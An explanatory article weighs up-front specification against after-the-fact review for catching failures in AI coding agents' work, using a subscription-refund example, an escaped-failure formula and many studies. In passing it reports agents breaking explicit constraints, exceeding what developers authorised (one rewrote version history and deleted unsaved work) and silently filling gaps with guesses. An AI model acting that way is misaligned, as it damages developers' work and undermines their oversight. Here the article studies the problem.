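# Specifying an AI agent's work in advance or reviewing it afterwards: which leaves fewer undetected failures

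## What it means to specify an agent's work, to review it, and to miss a failure

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs or operate websites. Agents do most of their work in software development, and coding agents are the best studied. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model in a loop that reads and writes files and runs commands and tests until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition.

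People who supervise AI agents can spend their time stating what they want before the agent starts (upstream specification) or checking what it produced after it has finished (downstream review). The practical question is which leaves fewer undetected failures. Most of the evidence on this question comes from software, where correctness is easiest to measure. Time for checking is short. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

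### One task from request to acceptance

Suppose a company sells yearly subscriptions for $120. Its billing program can charge customers but can't refund them, so the developer who maintains it asks a coding agent to add refunds. The developer is the requester, the person whose intention the agent's work should satisfy. The shortest workable request is a line or two telling the agent to refund customers when they cancel and to let support staff refund part of a payment.

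Before the agent starts, the developer can write requirements. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) defines a "spec" for a coding agent as a structured, natural-language description of the software's behaviour, written to guide the agent. It distinguishes the spec from the standing rules that apply to every task in a codebase. For refunds, the spec might require that the refunds on one payment never total more than the customer paid. A standing rule might be that all amounts in payments code use the Money type, a data format for sums of money (Ankit Jain, *How to Kill the Code Review*, 2026).

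The developer can also write tests. One test might record a payment of $120, refund $70, try to refund another $70, and check that the program refuses. This is an executable specification, a statement of wanted behaviour that a machine can check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and that the tool usually generates the tests along with the code. Tests generated this way are not independent evidence, because the developer has to check whether they match the intention as well as whether the code does.

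Many agents can draft a plan before they change anything. For a refund feature, the plan might be to add a refunds table to the database, put a button on the support staff's screen, and send each refund to the company that handles card payments. The developer can approve, amend or reject the plan. "Specification" in the broad sense includes an approved plan as well as requirements, examples, tests and formal properties, since all of them state what the requester wants before the agent acts. While the agent is running, the developer can watch its command log and stop it.

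The agent finishes with a patch, a set of changes to the program's files, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the shared version of the program. Colleagues can read the changed lines there, automated tests run on them, and somebody approves or refuses the merge. In this example the merge is the moment of acceptance, and an escaped failure is one that is still present but unnoticed at that moment. This includes a fault first discovered through a customer's complaint a month later, but not one that the reviewer saw and knowingly let through.

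### Three ways for the refunds to go wrong

Anyone who examines the patch needs some way to tell right behaviour from wrong, and so does any test. Software testers call this an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "no" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A test can confirm this only if it has the rule, which may come from a written specification, a person, the current behaviour of the code, or what a language model absorbed in training. An oracle drawn from the current code accepts whatever the code already does, including its errors. Just over half of the studies of language-model oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reached a verdict without a specification.

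Unlike the leap-year rule, which is public, refund rules depend on company policy. A customer cancels after nine months, and the new code pays back the full $120. The developer had wanted to refund only the three unused months, $30, but never wrote that down. This is a specification gap, in which the requester wants something that nobody stated. The code matches the request, so it passes any tests built from the request, and a reviewer who does not know the policy can read every line and approve the patch in good faith. The requester's reaction to a concrete case, such as "a customer who leaves in month nine gets $120", is what reveals the gap.

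Much smaller requests can be ambiguous in the same way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. A language model will typically produce the first. Only the user can say whether that reading was right, which is why Lahiri holds that specifications have no oracle except the user.

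The second refund failure breaks a rule the developer did write down, that refunds never exceed the payment. The agent's code compares each refund with the original payment but does not add up earlier refunds, so support staff can refund $70 twice on a payment of $120. This is a departure, a failure in which the work breaks something stated. To find it, a checker has to compare the work with the specification. A person can do that by reading the rule beside the patch, and the $70 test does it automatically. Neither method requires knowing the requester's unspoken wishes.

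Now suppose the developer has repaired both faults. A member of staff refunds $40. The payment company pays the money out, but its confirmation arrives late, and an older part of the billing program resends any request that goes unanswered for ten seconds. The customer receives $80, while the program records $40. The agent had tested its code against a stand-in for the payment company that always answered at once. This is an interaction failure, which appears only when the work is combined with the rest of the system or used in real conditions. A reviewer who remembers the resending code might suspect a problem, but the evidence comes from running the old and new code together while replies are slow. After release, comparing the payment company's records with the program's would provide the same evidence. Zietsman (2026) sorts defects by whether anyone could have specified them. It classes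 timing faults and partial network failures as defects that depend on the running system, and recommends monitoring the system in operation over reviewing the work before release to catch them.

These classes sort failures by what it takes to find them, and the same fault can change class. Once the developer writes down the unused-months rule, an agent's failure to follow it is a departure. A mistake in the specification is also a specification gap, because what the developer wants is still unstated. If the developer had wrongly typed "used months", for example, the tests would confirm the wrong refund.

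Field data show that gaps and departures are both common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 code repositories. A language model found and labelled episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine. In 38.33% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent broke an explicit constraint, which is a departure. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent misread the developer's intent (an episode could have several labels). In 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, wanting separate numbered pages,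 and the agent built a page that scrolls without end.

This study has no separate category for interaction failures. Some may be among the 17.82% of episodes with faulty code, where the cause is often unclear from the logs. The larger limitation is that Tang and colleagues could count only failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. The data therefore exclude escaped failures, and the percentages are weak evidence about what developers miss.

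### Preventing a failure and detecting one

Requirements, tests and reviews are all said to "catch" failures, which can mean either preventing them or detecting them. As a sentence in the requirements, the rule about total refunds can only prevent a failure. It makes the agent less likely to write the faulty comparison, but it doesn't reveal the fault if the agent writes it anyway. Böckeler saw agents fail in this way while trying out tools for specification-led development. One agent had notes describing classes (units of code) that already existed in the program. It treated the notes as a new specification and generated the classes a second time.

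The same rule, written as a test, can both prevent faults and detect them. An agent that has the test from the start can run it, see it fail and correct the code before anyone else looks. If the fault is still in the finished patch, the test fails and exposes it. A reviewer who spots the missing addition has found an existing fault, and somebody must still have it repaired and check the repair. Review doesn't prevent faults in the current task, but it can help with later tasks if the developer turns the finding into a new rule or test.

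*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) builds a general scheme on this distinction. "Guides" steer the agent before it acts, and "sensors" observe the result and feed corrections back. An agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and without sensors nobody finds out whether the guides worked. Böckeler adds that sensors can't establish correctness if the human never made clear what they wanted, which is an example of the specification gap.

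The double meaning of "catch" also affects how to read experiments. Zietsman ran three small trials with five faulty functions each and reports that executable scenarios written beforehand caught all fifteen errors. The errors were seeded faults, planted to measure how often a checker finds them, and Zietsman had aimed each scenario at a fault whose location was known. The trials therefore measured detection under favourable conditions, not whether an agent given the scenarios at the outset would have avoided the errors.

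Prevented failures are also harder to count than caught ones in ordinary work. A project's history includes failed tests and reviewers' comments, but not the double-refund bug that the agent avoided because its instructions included the requirement. A team that judges its methods by the failures it has a record of catching will tend to overrate review.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is the closest look at how people divide their effort. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

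The researchers found four kinds of oversight work. A priori control, the earliest, consists of settings and standing instructions that limit the agent before it receives any task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another kept the default settings. In co-planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together and split the job into small pieces, and sometimes the developer writes the few most important lines of code as an example. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent as it runs and intervening when it goes wrong. Post hoc review means examining and correcting the output afterwards. In the refund task, the Money rule is a form of a priori control, and the agreed list of database changes is part of co-planning.

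Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored it in real time. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers suggest that task size explains this. On production software, participants usually delegated small jobs, so there was little to watch. One participant said these jobs took a few dozen seconds to a minute. The finding may not hold for agents that run for hours, and the researchers call for studies of longer tasks.

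Review was common but uneven. One participant working on a large existing system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others checked the agent's plan instead of its code, treated passing tests as proof of correctness, skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. Reviewers also had to start over after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

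A study of seventeen experienced people, most of them at one well-funded company, cannot show how common these habits are. The answers divide into work before, during and after the agent's run partly because the interviewers asked about each stage. The study does show that some developers already treat preparation as a form of oversight. Several put effort into planning specifically to reduce later review and repair.

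### Four positions on where the effort should go

Practitioners and researchers disagree about where people should concentrate.

- Specify first: Jain, whose company Aviator sells tools to engineering teams, argues that the most valuable human judgement comes before any code exists, and Zietsman would put executable specifications first and leave AI reviewers only what these cannot cover.
- Review above all: Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, holds that, with agents producing code faster than people can read it, the hard part of engineering is now deciding whether to trust a change, which makes review the most leveraged skill in software.
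- Hand review to machines: Monperrus wants agents to replace mandatory human review, with people approving only high-risk changes, novel designs and code for which the law requires a named person to answer.
- Split the effort: Böckeler argues for guides and sensors together, with human attention going where it matters most.

The camps overlap in places. Osmani uses agents to sort incoming pull requests and bases the amount of review on how much damage a fault could do. Jain and Monperrus would both stop having people review routine patches, but they disagree about what should replace that review. Monperrus relies on a second, independent agent to review the first one's code. Jain expects such a reviewer to have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, and puts more weight on acceptance criteria that people write and machines check.

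## How prevention and detection combine to determine what escapes

A failure escapes only if the specification doesn't prevent it and the review doesn't catch it. The value of a minute spent on specification therefore depends on what review the developer has already done, and vice versa.

Suppose a developer spends u minutes per task on upstream specification and v minutes on downstream review. The expected number of escaped failures per 100 tasks is

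E(u, v) = Σₖ nₖ × (1 − pₖ(u)) × (1 − dₖ(v, u))

The sum runs over three classes of failure, k: specification gaps, departures and interaction failures. The number nₖ is how many failures of class k would occur in 100 tasks without any human effort. Of these, pₖ(u) is the share that u minutes of upstream work prevent, and dₖ(v, u) is the share of the remainder that v minutes of review catch. For example, if 10 specification gaps would occur, the specification prevents half of them and review catches 40% of the remaining five, then three escape.

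Software engineers have long used formulas of this kind. *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) describes one called COQUALMO, which predicts how many defects a finished program will contain. It multiplies the estimated number of defects of each type by the shares that survive automated analysis, human review and testing. In the formula, each share stays the same whatever the other techniques have done. That assumption is doubtful for agents' work, because what a developer writes beforehand can change what a reviewer can find afterwards.

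### Why the catch rate depends on the specification

A reviewer with a written standard can compare the work against it. In the refund task, a reviewer who knows the rule that refunds never exceed the payment will look for code that adds up earlier refunds. Without the rule, code that compares each refund only with the original payment looks sensible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 63% said they review an agent's code by comparing it with the requirements. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) called code that began from one's own specification "a lot less effort to review".

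The best measurement of the effect comes from *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on 47 public software design documents. Farrag planted nine defects in each document and, with an AI model's help, wrote fictional conversations in which a developer and an agent agreed on the designs. Some defects were agreed decisions missing from the document. A reviewer that had the conversation found 94.8% of these, and the same model with only the document found 62.4%. Other defects contradicted the agreement, such as a five-minute time limit where the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The reviewer found 98.3% of these with the conversation and 0.2% without it. For defects visible in the document itself, such as contradictory statements, the conversation made almost no difference (87.5% found with it, 88.4% without).

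The 0.2% is partly an artefact, since Farrag discarded any planted contradiction that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. The result for missing decisions is more informative, but it comes from AI reviewers checking designs, and people may gain less. The conversations were roughly 1,800 to 2,400 words long and would take a person eight to ten minutes to read, which is a large part of a short review. Farrag suggests that a brief record of decisions might serve the same purpose.

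Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, found the same effect by accident. In one trial, comments in the faulty code stated the rule that the code broke, so the AI reviewer was just comparing the two. When Zietsman reran the trial with neutral comments, the reviewer missed a wrong method of estimating interest rates in all five attempts, but still caught three of the other four faults every time.

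A written standard doesn't always help reviewers. In an experiment described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers who read the tests before the code found more defects in the tests but the same proportion of defects in the code. A specification can also lower dₖ by preventing the obvious failures and leaving the reviewer those that are harder to find. The formula allows for this because dₖ is a share of what remains after prevention. Checkers that tend to miss the same faults lower dₖ in the same way.

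### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 tasks would produce 12 gaps, 8 departures and 5 interaction failures without human effort, and that the developer has 20 minutes per task.

Spending all 20 minutes specifying the work in advance prevents 70% of gaps, 20% of departures and no interaction failures. It prevents few departures because the agent can break a rule no matter how clearly the developer states it. Spending all 20 minutes on review catches 20% of gaps, 50% of departures and 40% of interaction failures.

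With ten minutes spent on specification and ten on review, the specification prevents 50% of gaps and 15% of departures. Review then catches 35% of the remaining gaps, 50% of the remaining departures and 25% of the interaction failures. Ten minutes of review catches as large a share of departures as 20 minutes did before, because the reviewer can now check the work against the specification. The reviewer also notices more gaps, such as requirements that cover a cancellation in the first week but not one in the ninth month.

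| Use of the 20 minutes | Gaps that escape | Departures that escape | Interaction failures that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All upstream | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 5 × 1 = 5.0 | 15.0 |
| All review | 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 16.6 |
| Ten minutes each | 12 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 3.9 | 8 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 3.4 | 5 × 1 × 0.75 = 3.75 | 11.05 |

The even split leaves the fewest undetected failures, and upstream effort alone leaves fewer than review alone. The least certain figure is probably the 35% of gaps caught under the split. If it were only 10%, the split would leave 12.55 failures, which would still be the fewest.

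Now suppose the tasks are more routine and would produce 4 gaps instead of 12, with everything else unchanged. Upstream effort alone leaves 12.6 failures, review alone 10.2 and the even split 8.45. The split is still best, but review alone is now better than upstream effort alone, because there are fewer of the failures that upstream effort is good at preventing. With these figures, the two leave the same number of failures at 8.8 gaps per 100 tasks.

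Whether specification or review leaves fewer undetected failures therefore depends on the mix of failures. If a team finds review more productive than specification, its tasks may explain the result as much as its methods do.

The same reversal appears in real data on two ways of checking software. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) draws on an experiment in which students looked for planted faults in simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. Readers missed 70% of the faults in labels describing train routes and 33% of all other faults. Testers missed 29% of the route faults and 55% of the others. Route faults made up a quarter of the total, so readers missed fewer faults overall. Testers would have missed fewer if route faults had made up more than about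 34%.

Wagner (2006) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*. Wagner varied the inputs to a cost model of seven checking techniques to see which most affected the return on investment. The type of document containing the defects (requirements, design or code, for instance) accounted for 47% of the variation by itself, and the amount of effort for 12%. Wagner had no data on where defects lie and assumed that every location was equally likely, which may exaggerate the 47% figure.

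For coding agents, the mix of failures varies by setting. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up 49% of the episodes in which developers objected to command-line agents, and 32% for agents inside a code editor. Underspecified instructions caused 11% and 18% respectively. The two groups of developers also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not explain the difference. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested agents on jobs that span several code repositories. Inconsistencies between repositories were the main cause of 44% of a GPT model's failures and 29% of a DeepSeek model's. Many of these are interaction failures, though some would show up as soon as anyone tried to build the program.

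Practitioners' advice also varies by task. Markus Eisele, a developer advocate at IBM Research, argues in O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) that detailed specifications are worth the effort for predictable work, such as converting data between formats. For exploratory work, Eisele would state only the boundaries, because too much detail removes the flexibility that makes the agent useful.

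### The condition for the best division

The even split was only one of many possible divisions. With a fixed total of minutes, it pays to move a minute from review to specification as long as the minute removes more escaped failures there than it did in review. The best division is normally the point at which no such move helps in either direction. The last minute on each side then removes equally many escaped failures. In symbols, with p′ₖ for the rate at which prevention rises per upstream minute,

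Σₖ nₖ [p′ₖ(1 − dₖ) + (1 − pₖ) ∂dₖ/∂u] = Σₖ nₖ (1 − pₖ) ∂dₖ/∂v

The left side is the effect of one more minute spent on the specification. That minute prevents some failures, but this reduces undetected failures only to the extent that review would have missed them. It also gives the reviewer a better standard to check against, which raises the catch rate. The right side is the effect of one more minute of review, which can catch only failures the specification did not prevent.

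Applying the condition requires a full curve relating effort to results for both specification and review. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a common curve, in which effort s detects a share 1 − e^(−αs) of errors and α measures the checker's ability. Each extra unit of effort catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, so it catches fewer than the unit before.

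Curves of this shape can be drawn through the example's figures for 20 minutes upstream and 20 minutes of review. If the specification does not help the reviewer, the best division with 12 gaps is about 14 minutes upstream and 6 of review, where the last minute on each side removes roughly 0.36 failures per 100 tasks. That division leaves 14.7 failures, only slightly fewer than the 15.0 left by upstream effort alone. An even split leaves 14.8, compared with 11.05 in the table, which assumes that a written standard improves review. Most of the even split's advantage in the worked example therefore comes from that assumption. A team whose reviewers never open the specification should expect much less from dividing its time.

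### When one side should get all the time

With 4 gaps and the same curves, it is best to spend all 20 minutes on review, because the twentieth minute of review still removes 0.25 failures per 100 tasks, while the first upstream minute would remove only 0.24. In general, one side should get all the time if its last minute still removes more failures than the other side's first.

Even with diminishing returns, it can be best to spend all the time on either prevention or review. Suppose there is only one class of failure, each minute of prevention removes 5% of the remaining failures, and each minute of review removes 4%. Any minute spent on review would then remove more failures if spent on prevention, however much time the developer has already spent on prevention. If review improved to 6%, the whole budget should move to review. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in a model of workers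 deciding whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In that model, a tiny difference in ability can switch a rational worker from checking the output to not checking it at all.

Splitting effort between specification and review makes sense when some failures respond better to one than to the other, or when the specification makes review more effective. Littlewood and colleagues proved a version of this for checking methods. If two methods would do equally well when each is applied twice, applying each once does better, unless every fault is exactly as hard to detect with one method as with the other. They calculated from the railway data that one reading and one test would leave 18.9% of faults undetected, compared with 24.4% for two readings and 30.6% for two tests.

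The best answer can also lie at an extreme when the first few minutes achieve nothing. Wagner allows for S-shaped curves, in which detection rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A developer who needs 12 minutes to set up a test connection to the payment company will find no timing faults in a ten-minute review, so for those faults an even split wastes half the budget. With such curves, a division can satisfy the equal-minutes condition yet be a poor choice, so it has to be compared with both extremes.

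### Weighting failures by harm

The formula so far treats a badly labelled button and a double payment as equal. To correct this, multiply each class by the average harm hₖ that one of its failures does:

H(u, v) = Σₖ hₖ nₖ (1 − pₖ(u)) (1 − dₖ(v, u))

In the original example with 12 gaps, suppose a gap or a departure counts as 1 and an interaction failure counts as h. The weighted totals are 10 + 5h for upstream effort alone, 13.6 + 3h for review alone and 7.3 + 3.75h for the even split. Review alone has a lower total than upstream effort alone once h passes 1.8, and a lower total than the even split once h passes 8.4. A company that loses money on each interaction failure but only annoys a customer with each gap could easily have an h above 8.4.

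The harm from a fault depends on how often it causes trouble and how bad the trouble is. Wagner multiplies the probability that a fault causes a failure in use by the combined cost of repairing it at that stage and of the damage. PPI, a systems-engineering training company, describes similar work by spacecraft engineers, who extended COQUALMO to link detailed types of defect to operational flight risks so that they can see which checks reduce a particular risk.

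It makes sense to put rare, severe failures in a class of their own with a large hₖ, because an average over all departures would give them almost no weight. In 90.5% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, the developer lost only effort or trust. Eleven of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

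The weights also depend on who bears the harm. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker spends time and effort on checking, while the employer may lose more from a failure. A worker who rationally weighs that effort against their own losses can therefore check less than the employer would want.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, upstream effort can only prevent failures, but a mistaken specification, like the "used months" slip, creates a failure and gives the reviewer a reason to approve it. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a check of 300 formal programming problems, in which a human reviewer and attempts at machine-checked proof confirmed errors in 22. Fourteen of the errors were in the specifications. Only the human reviewer caught nine of those fourteen, after a theorem had been proved against the wrong statement.

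Longer specifications can also do harm. Eisele warns that when old plans and outdated design notes are left in, an agent can't tell which requirements are current. To represent this, nₖ would have to rise with some kinds of upstream effort, and u would have to include the minutes spent checking the specification.

The formula also assumes that developers decide everything they want before seeing any work, but people often discover what they want by looking at a first version. *Make all your tokens and your brainwork count* describes prototypes of several apps whose screens turned out to be confusing, and reports that no amount of time on the initial specification would have revealed the problem. In such cases, time spent specifying prevents few gaps before the first draft and many more after it. A better model would let the developer alternate between specifying and looking at the work, though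 not everyone does this when they can. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) found that students working with agents edited only 12% of their specifications after implementation had begun.

Finally, the formula adds human time for new checks to every task, although some checks can be reused without further human effort. Suppose the developer spends ten minutes writing the test that tries to refund $70 twice. If the test then runs on the next 40 changes to the billing program, that is 15 seconds of human time per change. A reviewer has to spend time reading each of the 40 changes. The saving lasts only as long as the refund rule stays the same, and a reviewer can get the same saving by turning a finding into a test.

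## Written requirements before the work starts

The oldest argument for careful requirements is that a mistake costs more to fix the longer it stays in a project. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported this in 1976 and drew it as a steep curve in the 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. According to figures summarised in a 2004 report on NASA projects, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to fix while people are still writing the requirements costs 5 units during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. If that holds generally, an hour spent on requirements can save days later.

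Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, call this the delayed issue effect and trace the evidence for it. Boehm's curve combines data on large systems from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The individual data points are unpublished, and for two of the companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours or money. Nearly every later citation leads back to Boehm's book or to related work. Menzies and colleagues found only five other sources with evidence from real projects. The NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples. Belief in the effect is still strong. In a small survey, 16 software engineers agreed more with the requirements version of it than with any of ten other supposed laws of their field.

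Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. For each defect, developers recorded the phase in which it entered the project and the phase in which they removed it. The delay is the gap between the two. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing all the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects removed there, so the figure includes finding the defect, repairing it and checking the repair.

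The median time developers took to remove a requirements mistake was 13 minutes in a requirements review, 10 in tests of single components, 33 in integration tests, which check components together, and 24 in tests of the whole system. These differences were not statistically significant. Removal time clearly rose only for planning mistakes, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in component tests. Because the times varied widely, the data are stronger evidence against a fiftyfold increase than against a doubling.

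All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their time, check their own work against a personal list of past mistakes and have colleagues inspect it. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. These teams removed 44% of defects before coding began, and less disciplined teams may see a steeper rise. The records stop at delivery, so they exclude repairs to software already in use. Menzies and colleagues do not rule out the effect and suggest it may persist in very large systems.

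Neither curve measures how likely a failure is to escape, because a defect gets a repair time only once somebody has found it. In the formula for escaped failures, the cost of a late repair belongs in the weight hₖ, the harm that one failure does. The case for written requirements depends first on pₖ, the share of failures they prevent, and the cost of late repairs doesn't show how large that share is. Coding agents probably make many repairs cheaper, but that doesn't help with a failure nobody has noticed.

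### Wrong content and poor wording

Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017), in *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, tested whether defects in requirements cause errors in the work that follows. They planted defects in part of a real company's specification and gave it to 41 students at the Technical University of Munich. The students had 45 minutes to write tests for the system it described and could not ask questions.

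One planted statement was obviously wrong because it had the system show an error message, rather than import the data, when the data were complete and valid. In a second, subtler error, an algorithm checked new records that the company wanted a member of staff to approve. Every student who received the correct statements wrote correct tests. Of those who received the obvious error, 80% noticed it and 47% wrote a correct test despite it. Nobody who received the subtle error noticed it, and all of them wrote the wrong test.

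Some of the students had just heard a briefing on the business that described the manual approval, but they did no better than the others. This is the same kind of mistake as "used months" in the refund rule, and it shows that a reader can miss such a mistake even after being told the right answer. The evidence is limited to one subtle defect and the roughly ten students who received both the briefing and the wrong statement. They had known the business for only a few minutes, and an experienced employee might have objected to the statement.

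Awkward wording caused much less trouble. The same experiment included negative versions of five positive requirements, such as "The user is not allowed to enter zero characters" in place of "The user must enter at least one character." The students' tests were correct about equally often, 93% of the time with the negative wording and 90% with the positive. They left the requirement out of their tests more often when it was negative (51% against 38%), but in a group this small that difference could easily be chance.

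Style guides for requirements also warn against the passive voice, because "the search results shall be returned" hides who or what returns them. In a 2014 experiment by Femmer and colleagues, 15 participants, mostly students, read seven one-sentence requirements and drew diagrams of the people, things and connections in them. Readers of passive sentences missed an average of 7.9 connections, compared with 4.1 for readers of active sentences, a statistically significant difference.

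Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024), in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements*, reanalysed the data with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible effects instead of giving a yes or no. The model accounted for differences in the participants' skill and in the difficulty of the sentences. Participants still did slightly worse with passive sentences, but the ranges overlapped so much that the researchers no longer consider the effect significant. The model also held constant how many people and things each participant had missed. This adjustment could remove part of a real effect, because a passive sentence might cause a missed connection by hiding a person. Neither analysis is conclusive, because the study had only 15 participants.

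Evidence for most other writing rules is just as thin. Frattini and colleagues cite a survey of 57 studies that proposed measures of requirements quality. Only 11 of those studies gave any empirical evidence that poor scores do harm. A developer with ten minutes for the refund specification would do better to ask whether "unused months" is really the rule than to polish its wording.

### What an agent does with an incomplete request

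In Munich, students with the flawed statements tried to ask questions even though the rules forbade it. A coding agent can also ask questions, but it can often finish the job without asking any. Code has to do something in every case the program meets, so the model has to choose what happens wherever the request leaves that open. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, call this "assumption injection". Nothing in the finished code shows that there was a choice, so a line that refunds $120 in month nine looks as deliberate as any other.

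A clarifying question prevents this kind of failure only if the agent recognises that the request leaves something open, considers it important enough to interrupt the requester, and gets a correct answer. The first condition is the hardest to meet. For example, an agent that takes "refund customers when they cancel" to mean a full refund won't notice that the request doesn't specify the amount.

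Answering an agent's questions also takes some of the time the questions are meant to save. Suppose the refund request leaves ten choices open and the agent would guess nine of them correctly. If each answer takes a minute, asking about all ten takes half of a 20-minute budget and prevents one failure. Asking only about the three choices that affect how much money customers get back takes three minutes, and prevents the failure if the wrong guess is among those three.

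The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure on its own. A better one would be the number of wrong guesses those questions prevent per minute of the requester's time. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment doesn't provide this figure. They sorted participants' 718 messages to ChatGPT by purpose, but did not report how often it replied with a question instead of an answer.

### Restoring the missing information

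Their experiment does measure the effect of making people write down what a request leaves out. All 72 participants had taken courses in requirements engineering. Each received one of two short Python tasks with deliberate gaps. One was to write a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", with those hours left undefined. The other was to determine whether a set of requests could be met with limited resources.

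A third of the participants went straight to ChatGPT. Another third first filled in a short template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also covered invariants (rules that must hold in every case), things the program must never do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. Everyone used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Participants wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them before submitting it. The researchers ran 33 held-out tests on each submitted program.

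| Held-out tests failed | No written specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Choosing between valid answers | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The short template reduced failures by 9% and the long one by 47%. These failures are close to escaped failures because they remained after participants had checked their work and handed it in. Participants suspected that some tests would fail but didn't know which. Even with the long template, only one program in 24 passed every test.

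The 47% may not carry over to developers working on their own projects. The held-out tests enforced what the researchers considered plausible rules for the task, and participants could not ask what those rules were. The long template's headings also resemble the test categories, so people who used it had guidance on what to specify. People making real requests know more about what they want, but a template's headings may not match the gaps in their requests. The long template's advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest. A simple comparison of the three groups was strongly significant, but in a model that accounted for the task, the long template's advantage was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

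Onagh and Nayebi tried to identify which parts of a specification matter most. Functional requirements, invariants and prohibitions were most strongly associated with passing tests, while acceptance criteria were negatively associated. The negative result is probably weak evidence about acceptance criteria themselves. Only the short template gave them their own heading, so the comparison largely repeats the difference between the two groups.

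Participants left many elements of their written specifications out of their messages to ChatGPT. They mentioned only 60% of the elements in their long specifications and 45% in their short ones. Those who included more elements had fewer failures (14.1 against 19.5), but the difference was not significant after adjustment. An agent that reads the specification file itself avoids these omissions.

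The specifications also changed how participants judged their code. Without one, they overestimated the share of tests their code would pass by 23 percentage points, and with the long template they underestimated it by 22. The two errors are about the same size, although Onagh and Nayebi describe the change as better calibration. Underestimating is safer, since people who doubt their code have a reason to keep checking it, but the experiment didn't test whether they would then find more failures.

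### Rules that a team writes once

Some of the information missing from requests is the same for every task, so a team can write it once and reuse it. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested a reusable 267-word text for programs that handle payments, health records and insurance. The text forbids binary floating-point numbers for money because they cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. It also requires that repeated payment requests not take effect twice and that all times include a time zone.

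Dhuri gave 50 programming tasks to five models, once with this text and once without, and registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The study's rules forbade replacing any output after seeing it. Nine automatic checkers, each looking for one kind of defect, found 148 defects in the programs written without the text and 23 in those written with it. Bandit, a security scanner developed by others, found 53 problems of medium or high severity without the text and 11 with it.

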